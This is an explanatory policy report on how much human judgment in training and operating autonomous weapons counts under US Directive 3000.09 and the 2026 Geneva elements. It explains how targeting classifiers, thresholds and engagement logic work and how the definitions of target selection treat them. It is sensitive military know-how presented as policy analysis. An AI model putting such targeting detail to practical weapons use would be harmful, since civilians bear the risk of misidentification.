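# Human involvement in training and in operation under autonomous weapons policy

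## Autonomous weapons, trained models and the rules in question

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Navies have used such weapons for decades. The Phalanx gun on US warships can detect an incoming missile on radar, track it and open fire without a sailor's approval. Engineers wrote the rules that older systems like this one use to recognize targets. An object counts as a threat if it flies fast enough and straight enough at the ship. In many newer weapons, a machine-learning model recognizes targets using a rule that software derives from thousands of examples. People shape this rule through the examples they supply rather than by writing it themselves.

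Most governments accept that people should keep control over the use of force, which they can do at several points. Developers choose the training examples, testers examine the finished weapon, a commander decides to use it in an attack, and sometimes an operator watches and can call the attack off. Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense ("the Directive") sets the rules for American weapons. Internationally, the nearest thing to a common position is a set of elements for a future instrument ("the Geneva elements"), which government experts adopted at UN talks in September 2026. Both texts require human judgment over force, so it matters whether a judgment made during development can count toward that requirement or whether it has to come from the people who use the weapon.

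### From sensor to strike

A loitering munition is a drone with an explosive charge that circles over an area and looks for targets such as air-defense vehicles. A trained model, usually a neural network, processes the images from the drone's camera one by one. The model outlines the objects in each image and gives every object a score between 0 and 1 for each category it has learned, such as "air-defense vehicle", "truck" and "bus". Tracking software then links the outlines from one image to the next, so that a vehicle that passes behind a tree does not count as a new one when it reappears. Many designs add an infrared or radar sensor, because an ordinary camera is of little use in fog or at night.

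A high score does not yet trigger an attack. That is the job of the engagement logic, which programmers usually write by hand as ordinary code. A simple version attacks an object x if

s(x) ≥ τ, and x lies inside area A, and the time is before T,

where s(x) is the model's score for "air-defense vehicle" and τ is a threshold, say 0.9. When all the conditions hold, the guidance software steers the drone into the object and the charge goes off. Typically the developers fix τ before the weapon reaches a military unit, whereas the person who plans the attack enters A and T. A single line of code can therefore combine a decision from a laboratory, perhaps years old, with one from the same morning.

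The score depends on what the sensors detect and on the distinctions labeled in the training data. If the labels don't distinguish vehicles whose crews are surrendering, the model will score those vehicles like any others.

### How developers make the model

Developers first collect data, which for the drone would be images of military and civilian vehicles from exercises, earlier operations, satellites or computer simulation. Annotators then draw a box around each vehicle and label it with its category. They need instructions for unclear cases, such as a burnt-out tank or a pickup truck with a machine gun on the back.

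Next comes the training itself. A model contains a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, often many millions of them. The training software shows the model an image, compares the model's output with the annotator's label, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over the whole collection, many times. In symbols, the software looks for parameters θ that make

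(1/N) · Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible. Here xᵢ is one of the N images, yᵢ its label, f_θ(xᵢ) the model's output, and L a penalty that grows with the error. The quantity is an average. A situation that appears in three images out of a hundred thousand hardly moves it, unless the developers deliberately give those images more weight. Some models learn from simulated experience instead of labeled images. In that case the developers write a reward, a number that goes up when the simulated weapon does what they want, and the reward takes the place of the labels.

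Testers then run the model on images not used in training and count the real targets it missed and the other objects it mistook for targets. Raising the threshold τ reduces wrong attacks but increases missed targets. At release, the developers freeze the parameters and install the model in the weapon, where it normally stays the same until somebody installs an update. The test results hold only to the extent that the test images resemble the place where the weapon is used. A difference between the two, known as distribution shift, can make a good model unreliable without any visible sign.

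"Training" can mean personnel training, which is teaching soldiers to use their equipment, or model training, which is adjusting a model's parameters. In military policy it nearly always means personnel training, so a rule that requires "adequate training" for an autonomous weapon is usually about training soldiers.

### Judging a class of situations and judging one attack

In model training, a person decides how the weapon will treat a whole class of situations. A decision to label armed pickup trucks as military, or to set τ at 0.9, applies to every truck the weapon later encounters, in places and on dates that nobody knows yet. Operation runs from the decision to use a weapon in a particular attack until the weapon is spent or switched off. During this period, a person judges that one attack, with its actual place, time and people.

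Suppose, for illustration, that the drone's model flags 90 percent of air-defense vehicles and wrongly flags 1 percent of civilian trucks, and that both rates hold in the field. A commander sends several such drones to search an area near a port with five air-defense vehicles and 1,000 trucks. On average, the models will flag 4.5 air-defense vehicles and 10 trucks, so more than two thirds of the flagged objects will be civilian. In a stretch of desert with five air-defense vehicles and only 20 trucks, they will flag an average of 4.5 air-defense vehicles and 0.2 trucks, so about 96 percent of the flagged objects will be real targets. The model, threshold and error rates are the same in both cases. The developers could measure the error rates, but only someone who knows the area and the conditions that day can know how many trucks are likely to be there.

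The operator and the developer know different things, and the operator's later judgment is not always better. A developer can study thousands of errors at leisure and correct their cause, while an operator may have a few seconds and a poor picture on a screen.

Debates about autonomous weapons usually describe human involvement in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a weapon finds, selects and engages a target. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person has selected or approved the target. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene after a person has activated the weapon, which means putting it into a state in which it can engage. The same drone can work in all three ways, and jamming its radio link in mid-flight can leave a supervised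 drone unsupervised.

These terms describe operation only. Many human decisions made during training may still shape how a weapon behaves when it operates with no human in the loop. An operator who approves every strike may see only the objects the model has already picked out. The terms are therefore a rough guide to human control. The Directive does not generally require an operator to approve each attack.

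### What the law of war asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack regardless of what software the weapon contains. Three of its rules matter most for autonomous weapons.

The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and keep civilian harm low, and to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

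Model training bears most directly on distinction, because a classifier sorts objects into categories, but the model's categories may not match the law's. For example, a school bus carrying troops to the front may be a lawful target, while a tank crew that has surrendered is not. Proportionality is harder for a developer to label in advance, because the military advantage of destroying a vehicle depends on the circumstances that day. Lawyers disagree about whose judgment the three rules require, and when.

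### The Directive since 2012

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was the first version of the Directive. It is internal policy that binds the department's staff, and the department's leaders can change it without a vote in Congress. It covers design, development, testing, fielding (making a weapon available for operational use) and actual use. It does not cover cyber operations, unarmed drones or mines.

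The directive's central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected. The 2012 version also requires realistic testing and, for weapons outside a few permitted categories, approval by two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before fielding. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the conditions for that approval, except the legal review.

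The department reissued the Directive on 25 January 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributed the update to changes in the department and the world over a decade, and to a standing requirement to renew directives at intervals. An official whose remarks appear on the website of DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology program, called the new version "a clarification, not a major change". It clarifies, among other things, which weapons need the additional senior review, and it keeps the standard of human judgment. For weapons with trained models, the most relevant addition is a requirement that the design, development, deployment and use of systems with AI be consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI and its strategy for responsible AI. The policy section of the 2012 version had not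 mentioned AI.

It is unclear whether the department amended, replaced or waived any part of the 2023 version in 2025 or 2026. Some indirect evidence suggests that the definitions were still in force in the summer of 2026, since Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for updating them, amid disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. Waivers are harder to trace than amendments because a waiver can concern a single weapon, and the 2012 version, at least, did not require the department to publish one.

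The department is also reorganizing the forces that would use such weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a memo of 30 November that calls for a commander to be nominated by 7 January 2027 and initial operations to begin on 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing authorities as necessary if Congress does not act. The plan does not in itself change the Directive, whose 2012 version already told the heads of combatant commands to use autonomous weapons only in line with their design, testing and approval. But the command is meant to speed up adoption,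 and more weapons on a shorter schedule would mean more work for the people who test and approve them.

### The Geneva talks and the decision of November 2026

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks back to three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records that the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts at the end of 2016.

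In 2023 they gave this group a more definite task, to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The experts were to write down what an agreement would contain and leave open whether it would be a treaty or something weaker. They spent 30 days in formal session over three years on a draft known as the rolling text. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opened with the proviso that nothing had reached consensus until everything had. The proviso turned out to matter, since UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft of the final report dated 3 September 2026, one day before the group adopted the report.

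The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, includes a summary of the result by the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The elements characterize lethal autonomous weapon systems, affirm that IHL applies to them, and require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, with some detail on how people exercise it. They also include measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. These elements rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. The last measures cover responsibility and accountability. Because the text refers to the life cycle, it also covers stages before operation, although a measure to reduce risk during development is not necessarily an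 exercise of control over force.

Delegations at the same meeting had very different views of the outcome. Austria complained that a few states had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. It still wanted the elements to become the basis for negotiating a protocol. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted that human control was important for complying with IHL and wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. Britain and China supported further work within the CCW.

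The parties took up the report at their Review Conference in Geneva from 16 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the week by calling for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026), a reprint of a UN News report. Two days later the International Committee of the Red Cross, the traditional guardian of IHL, warned in its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

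In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Around 100 wanted some kind of binding rules, according to a Reuters figure in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, and under the consensus rule any one of them could have blocked agreement.

In the early hours of 21 November, the parties reached a compromise and agreed to launch the "elaboration" of an international instrument over the next two years. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). He expected the work to clarify which weapons IHL already forbids and which ones states could regulate. Whether the instrument will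 be binding is still undecided. For now, the Geneva elements record what the group's members were prepared to accept in September 2026 and create no new legal duties. According to The News International, some observers and former military officials think states should prepare for a separate process outside the CCW, where no single government could hold up the rest.

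## What the definitions count as human involvement

The Directive and the Geneva elements classify weapons by what people do around the time of an attack, not by how developers made the software. Two drones fall into the same category if operators use them in the same way, even if one's targeting model took three years of careful labeling and the other's took a weekend. Rules about development exist, but they are separate from the definitions. Neither the Directive nor the December 2025 draft of the Geneva elements explains whether human judgment during development can make up for its absence in the field.

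### The Directive's categories

In the 2023 Directive, the Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, after activation, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". An operator is a person who operates a platform or weapon system, so an engineer who labels training images isn't one. The glossary does not define activation, but the word "further" means that only intervention after activation counts. An engineer's work on the model comes before activation, so it cannot make an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous.

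Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are designed to let an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions. They are still autonomous because they need no further input to attack. For example, a sailor who stands ready to switch off a Phalanx gun is supervising an autonomous weapon.

A semi-autonomous weapon is intended, once a person has activated it, to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. By itself, it can find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself on the final approach. It can still be semi-autonomous if all of these functions run on trained models. A forty-year-old gun that selects its own targets using hand-written rules is autonomous, even though it uses no machine learning.

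The semi-autonomous category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. The missile itself can't guarantee that it will hit the target its crew intended. The crew relies on tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that only selected targets lie in the "acquisition basket", the area the missile's seeker searches when it switches on. The classification of these missiles therefore depends partly on how well people aim and time the shot.

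The Directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. A specific group is a discrete one, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks, and not a general class or a type, such as one model of tank. A developer therefore cannot select a target in the Directive's sense. Teaching a classifier to recognize T-72 tanks singles out a type, as does a commander's order to attack any T-72 in a valley, so in both cases the weapon selects the target.

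These definitions grew out of existing practice. The United States told the UN in 2024 that its military had first surveyed how it used advanced weapons with autonomous functions, and that it meant the definition of an autonomous weapon to describe systems like Phalanx and the Aegis ship-defense system. *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a US working paper for the Geneva talks, had already stated that the definitions depend on whether people can rely on a weapon to select and engage targets, not on how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is.

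The Directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force, including jamming as well as explosives. It excludes cyber operations, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and anything that is not a weapon system.

The two main definitions overlap, because one depends on what a weapon can do and the other on what people intend it to do. Read literally, both cover a missile that can find tanks by itself but that its crew means to fire only at tanks they have picked. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva talks, classifies such a missile by how it is used. It is semi-autonomous if an operator identifies a specific tank and fires the missile at it, and autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and engage whatever tanks it finds. The statement stresses that the missile's technical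 characteristics are identical in both scenarios.

### Paragraph 25 of the Geneva report

The GGE on LAWS in Geneva called its text a "characterization" and avoided the word "definition". Its December 2025 draft described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The adopted wording is in paragraph 25 of the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, and the international lawyer Aurel Sari analyzed it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The components now need only be "operating together". The combination must be "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life as the result and with no intervention by "a human being operating the system".

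That last phrase has much the same effect as the Directive's word "operator". Only intervention by the person operating the weapon counts, so a developer's earlier choices do not, however much they affect what happens.

The words "capable of" settled a dispute over whether the text should use "to" or "can". On 1 September the delegates considered a version in which the components operate together *to* identify, select and engage. Israel liked it because it tied the components more clearly to those functions, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting. Britain wanted the word "can" back, and Germany, Japan, Norway, Canada and Belgium were among those who agreed. With "to", a government could argue that a weapon falls outside the text because its makers built it for something else, whereas "can" makes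 the test what the weapon is able to do.

The group adopted a characterization based on a system's ability. Hours before the adoption, the chair stated for the record that the characterization does not depend on the purpose for which a system was designed or on its primary function, according to another automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals framed in those terms and had not adopted them.

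The two texts differ here. Under the Directive, the department can treat a missile as semi-autonomous because it intends to use it that way. The heads of combatant commands must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside the permitted categories without specific approval, but this check is internal to the department. A foreign inspector who took the missile apart would learn what it can do, but not how the department intends to use it.

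A test based only on capability can also be too broad. Many guided missiles could select targets by themselves if their crews let them, but few governments want every such missile to count as an autonomous weapon when a crew has chosen the target. Subparagraph (a) of paragraph 25 addresses this. In the December draft, it was a single sentence that kept a weapon within the characterization even if an operator had set the parameters of the target. The adopted version keeps that rule where people have specified only a set of potential targets or their characteristics. It excludes cases in which the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or specific group of targets.

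Under the chair's recorded understanding, a particular formation that personnel have identified is a specific group, but a category or class of targets is not if the system itself determines which objects in it to identify, select and engage. The Directive makes almost the same distinction between a tank formation and a type of tank.

The exclusion depends on how a weapon is used, while the rest of the text concerns what it can do. This leaves unclear whether a drone that can search for its own targets falls outside the characterization whenever a crew assigns it a single tank. The chair asked delegations to read the sentences together and consistently, which does not fully resolve the question. The most likely reading is that the drone does fall outside it for that attack. Otherwise, the exclusion would apply only to weapons that cannot select targets at all, and those never met the description.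 However, this reading works only for rules about attacks. A legal review takes place before anybody has planned an attack, so the reviewers must rely on the weapon's abilities and expected uses.

The delegates also disagreed about how much a person has to determine for the exclusion to apply. The version of 31 August required the personnel to determine the target "and the moment of engagement". Norway, like Brazil, thought that choosing the target was not enough and wanted the choice to cover the circumstances of the engagement. Israel replied that the essential question was who determines the target, since that person makes the critical judgment. China pointed out that passively activated weapons, whose operators cannot know the moment of engagement in advance, have existed since the First World War, so the extra condition would make the definition cover many weapons that are not autonomous.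 Singapore objected that nobody can "determine" the weather or an adversary's next move, and proposed that personnel take the anticipated circumstances into account.

The dispute was over how long before an attack a human may choose the target. If it matters only who chose the target, a choice made last week counts as much as one made a minute ago, even if the target is a tank that has since parked next to a clinic. The chair's final understanding covers who determined the group of targets but does not mention timing or circumstances.

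The reference to loss of life narrows the text less than it seems to. Belgium and Denmark had worried that an earlier phrase, "with lethal force", would exclude weapons that ought to be covered. Subparagraph (b) concerns effects, and according to the chair, it keeps a weapon with the described capability within the characterization whenever someone uses it. The corresponding clause in the December draft gave damage to objects and injury as examples. Subparagraph (c) allows the whole characterization to be revised in the future.

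### One drone on three missions

Suppose a military has a drone with a classifier for one type of tank. The developers have frozen its parameters and fixed its threshold.

On Monday an operator picks out a single tank on a video feed and sends the drone to destroy it. The drone is semi-autonomous under the Directive because an operator has selected an individual target. On the reading above, it is also outside paragraph 25 for this attack. On Tuesday the operator picks a column of eight tanks on a particular road and lets the drone choose which one to hit. The drone's classification stays the same in both texts because the column is a specific group. On Wednesday a commander orders the drone to search a hundred square kilometers for any tank of that type. The drone is now an autonomous weapon under the Directive and falls within paragraph 25.

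The labels, parameters and threshold are the same as on Monday, but the risk changes with how much of the work of finding the target a person did beforehand. At the earlier drone's 1 percent error rate on civilian trucks, the classifier produces 10 false alarms on average in a search area with 1,000 trucks on Wednesday, but almost none with two trucks near Tuesday's column. An operator who picks out a target has usually also seen some of its surroundings, and so leaves the classifier fewer chances to make a mistake.

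So the definitions track something that matters, but they don't depend on the quality of the model. If the developers halve the error rate, Wednesday's expected false alarms fall from 10 to 5, but the drone is exactly as autonomous as before. The Monday drone remains semi-autonomous even if the error rate doubles. An actual error doesn't change the category either. If the drone loses the tank beside the barn and hits a similar vehicle nearby, the result is an "unintended engagement" under the Directive, meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets.

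The two texts may classify a drone differently if it is sent against several targets that an operator has individually identified, such as three tanks in three different places. The Directive uses the phrase "individual targets", in the plural, so the drone is semi-autonomous under it. On 1 September, however, Norway understood the draft exclusion to cover only a single highly individualized target, such as a vehicle with a known license plate, or a single group that is together in space and time, such as a convoy on a certain road. Norway gave the example of a weapon sent against three enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield, which it would count as autonomous even if a person had identified each one. Israel, at the same meeting, referred to the "specific target or specific targets". The chair's example of a formation does not settle which reading is correct.

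### What "training" refers to

The word "training" occurs ten times in the body of the 2023 Directive and always refers to training people. The military services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. The Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness oversees training programs for individuals and units. The sentence that calls for "training, doctrine, and tactics" applicable to the weapon in question also refers to training soldiers, though a machine-learning engineer could misread it. The term "machine learning" does not occur, and "model" refers to a model of tank or aircraft.

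Other provisions address how a trained model is made. Technologies and data sources must be transparent to relevant personnel, who must also be able to audit and explain them. The department must take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in its AI. A substantial change in a weapon's algorithms can require a new senior review. Testers must confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", which for a neural network presumably means retraining it.

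The first of the department's ethical principles for AI, which the Directive reproduces, covers the department's engineers as well as its operators. It requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and makes them responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. But the principle applies to AI of any kind and does not mention force. The Directive's central requirement is more specific: designers must leave room for commanders and operators to exercise judgment over the use of force.

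The glossary has no entry for "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the definitions set no minimum. Still, it would be hard to argue that good training data alone could satisfy the requirement, because the text specifies who must be able to exercise that judgment and does not include annotators.

The word "training" occurs three times in the December 2025 Geneva draft. One use is in a clause that would let states keep a minimum number of otherwise unlawful weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. The other two concern instruction for commanders, operators and other personnel. Two clauses concern models. One is against unintended bias "in data sets", and the other is meant to stop a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through "real-time machine learning".

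The draft nevertheless came closer than the Directive to treating development as a time when people exercise control. It called for states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control across the lifecycle", and it required them to take its prohibitions and measures into account in design and development. But the measures it listed for securing control, such as a responsible chain of command, limits on the duration and area of an attack, and a way to deactivate the weapon, apply almost entirely to operation. Judgement and control must also be "context-appropriate", and a developer knows the context of a future attack only in outline.

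Much of this changed in the final session. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes that weakened the text. The adopted version no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The last four terms were not in the December draft, so they were presumably added and then removed during 2026.

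This account is compatible with the chair's later description of the elements, which mentions risk-reduction measures at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. The text can cover the life cycle and require legal reviews before use without naming design and development. A statement by Türkiye shortly before the adoption gives some idea of the final arrangement. It places legal reviews in paragraph 37 and lists that paragraph among those worded as "must", whereas the December draft had only "should". Türkiye took such wording to reflect each state's existing obligations, and read paragraph 36(d) as permitting autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorized beforehand.

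Türkiye also stated for the record that, in its view, nothing in the report requires states to share source code or "training data sets". Here "training" did refer to models, and the statement was meant to keep the data private.

### The clauses sorted by stage

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. Dozens of states have endorsed it, but it does not bind them. It covers military AI in general, including software that only supports decisions. The table sorts the main commitments of the Declaration, the Directive and the December 2025 Geneva draft by the stage at which people have to act on them.

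| Stage | The Directive (2023) | Geneva draft (December 2025) | Political Declaration (November 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and model training | Auditable data sources; less unintended bias; room for operators' judgment | Less bias in data sets; prohibitions taken into account in design | Auditable methods and data sources; less unintended bias |
| Testing and approval | Realistic tests; legal review; senior review of some weapons | Realistic tests; legal review | Rigorous tests; legal review; senior oversight of high-consequence uses |
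| Personnel training | Certified operators who understand the weapon's limits | Instruction for commanders and operators | Users and approvers who understand limits and automation bias |
| Decision to attack | Appropriate care; compliance with the law of war and rules of engagement | Human legal assessment; limits on targets, time, area and number of engagements | Appropriate care; well-defined uses |
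| During the attack | Stop or ask the operator if the weapon cannot keep within its limits | Timely deactivation or self-destruction; no significant change of mission parameters without a person | Ability to disengage or deactivate |
| Changes after fielding | Monitoring and new tests | Review of changes that significantly affect targeting | Monitoring of safety features in self-learning systems |

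Some of these clauses concern more than one stage. For instance, a time limit on an engagement requires a commander to choose the limit and a designer to build a weapon that stays within it.

In all three texts, the design requirements concern the quality of the product, such as whether the data are biased and whether anyone can audit them. The rows on the attack cover a particular use of force, with limits that somebody has to set for that occasion. An annotator can meet every requirement in the design row without knowing where or when the weapon will attack. The texts distinguish the two stages in practice by giving different people different duties, but they never state the distinction as a principle.

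The European Union's AI Act, a civilian law, explicitly distinguishes the *provider*, who develops an AI system or puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, who uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system before it goes on the market, such as a stop button, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a check by a second person, or do both. Another article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

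The Act also uses "training" in both senses and distinguishes them by defining "training data" as data for fitting an AI system's learnable parameters. Article 10 sets rules for the quality of this data, which are separate from the requirements for human oversight. Even the measures that a provider builds into a system under Article 14 are for oversight during use. A company that labels its data well still has to make sure that somebody can stop the system.

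The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so none of this applies to them. The Act has some appeal as a model for military rules because it makes clear who has which duties. But it assumes a provider and a deployer with separate duties, whereas a defense ministry may write the specification, supply the data and use the weapon.

### Systems that only recommend targets

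A model can influence who gets attacked without being part of an autonomous weapon. Suppose the tank classifier runs on a server at a headquarters, where it searches drone footage and gives officers a list of suspected tanks. An officer approves one, and a crew fires a missile at it. A person has selected the target, so the missile is semi-autonomous. The classifier applies no force, and if it is not a weapon system, the Directive does not cover it.

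If the same classifier is inside the missile and points out tanks to the crew, the Directive does apply, because it lists that function for semi-autonomous weapons. The officer at headquarters and the missile crew may be doing much the same thing, accepting or rejecting a model's suggestion. The department's ethical principles for AI and the Political Declaration cover the software on the server, but the Directive's testing rules for weapons don't.

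There are legal and practical reasons for drawing the line at the use of force. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguishes decision-support systems, which produce assessments, predictions and recommendations, from autonomous weapons, which engage targets themselves and therefore fall under the law on weapons. He also expects the two to perform different tasks for the foreseeable future, because a headquarters has far more computing power and information than a drone. He expects the drone to perform mostly the last steps, such as matching an object against a target profile, after people and other systems have narrowed down the possible targets.

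The adopted wording of paragraph 25 makes this line less clear by replacing "functionally integrated" with "operating together". The earlier phrase suggested that a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The chair maintained that the new phrase has the same meaning. Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, doubted this. In a network, one sensor may find a candidate target, a program elsewhere may validate it, and any of several weapons may attack it. The combination can change between engagements. Since the text refers to capability, a component might count merely because it can contribute.

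On that reading, the headquarters classifier would become part of an autonomous weapon system if its output went straight to a drone that attacked without anyone's approval. A state might then have to include the classifier in the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires for new weapons. Sari thinks it is unclear whether the experts intended this. Including trained models would make sense, because the attack would depend on the classifier's identification wherever the server was located. The case for including sensors that merely could be connected to such a weapon is weaker, and a rule that covered them all would be hard to apply.

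### Whether the American definitions need an update

The department's drive to put AI into weapons has revived the argument over its definitions. Tan wants them updated rather than overhauled. The American government defends them by arguing that a definition based on function remains useful as technology changes. Phalanx has no neural network and a new drone may have several, but the important fact in both cases is that people rely on the weapon to select targets. A definition based on neural networks would exclude Phalanx and would need rewriting whenever engineers changed their methods.

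That defense is convincing within its scope, but it does not resolve the problem with "intended", which the Geneva experts avoided by looking at capability. The wording matters because the department exempts a weapon from senior review if it intends to use the weapon only in a semi-autonomous way. Replacing "intended" with "capable" would close that gap but would also send many familiar missiles to the department's most senior officials for review.

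The word "select" poses a deeper problem because, as Sari points out, it has two possible meanings. If it covers both the operator's choice of a target category and the weapon's discovery of an object in that category, selection is never fully automatic. If it refers only to the weapon's step, the definition ignores what the people contributed. He would prefer definitions based on the division of labor between operator and system.

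According to Sari, the usual assumption is that operators define a target profile and the weapon looks for matches. When the weapon uses a neural network, operators define only part of that profile. The operator chooses "tank" from a menu, but the training examples have already determined whether a burnt-out hull or a tracked excavator will be classified as one. An operator who has never seen those examples can only estimate what the weapon will treat as a tank.

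An update could make this contribution visible without creating a new category of weapon. It could simply require, for any weapon with a trained model, a record of what its target categories include and which cases the developers left out. Sorting weapons by how developers made their software would group Monday's drone with Wednesday's, although Wednesday's leaves far more to the classifier. The Directive already applies its AI principles to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so the requirement would apply whichever label a weapon receives.

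## What people decide when a targeting model is trained

Developers of a targeting model choose the classes of object it can recognize, the images it learns from, the labels on those images, the quantity that training optimizes, and the score at which the weapon fires. These choices apply to every later attack until somebody changes the model or its settings.

### Classes, images and labels

A classifier can only sort objects into classes that its developers have defined. If they define "tank", "truck" and "bus", the model will label an ambulance as a truck or a bus, or give it a low score for all three. A commander then cannot set the weapon to spare ambulances specifically, because the model has no class for them.

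The choice of classes also affects how long a label stays true. The label "tank" will nearly always still be right a year later, while "bus carrying troops" may be out of date within the hour. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships, from objects that become military only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The ICRC therefore wanted the Geneva elements to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature, as earlier drafts had done. It also wanted a ban on weapons whose target profile represents people, because it found it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which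 such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations.

Developers often inherit their classes because they start from a model that someone else trained on public images. MS COCO, a common choice of image collection, has 91 classes, which include apples and suitcases but not tanks. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested models of this kind on military footage. To make the comparison possible, they merged tanks, military trucks, cars and buses into a single class, "vehicle". That is reasonable in a study, but a weapon that used the same classes could not distinguish a tank from a bus.

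The images determine the conditions in which anyone can trust the model's error rates. The footage in that study came from STORE, a European defense project that filmed 80 videos at two sites. The 13 aerial videos were all filmed at Fontevraud-l'Abbaye in France, in mild weather with some rain, and the 67 ground videos were all filmed at Kongsberg in Norway, where the snowy scenes were recorded. Liezenga and colleagues used the footage only to evaluate models. If developers trained a drone's model on it, the training data would include no aerial views of snow, and a unit flying the drone in winter could not tell this from the drone's menu.

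Military images are also scarce. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga et al., 2026) describes a collection from public sources with about 50 images for each of 18 classes of military vehicle. According to the paper, operational footage tends to be lower in quality than academic data and covers far fewer environments. Developers who buy a model from a third party may know little about the data used to train it.

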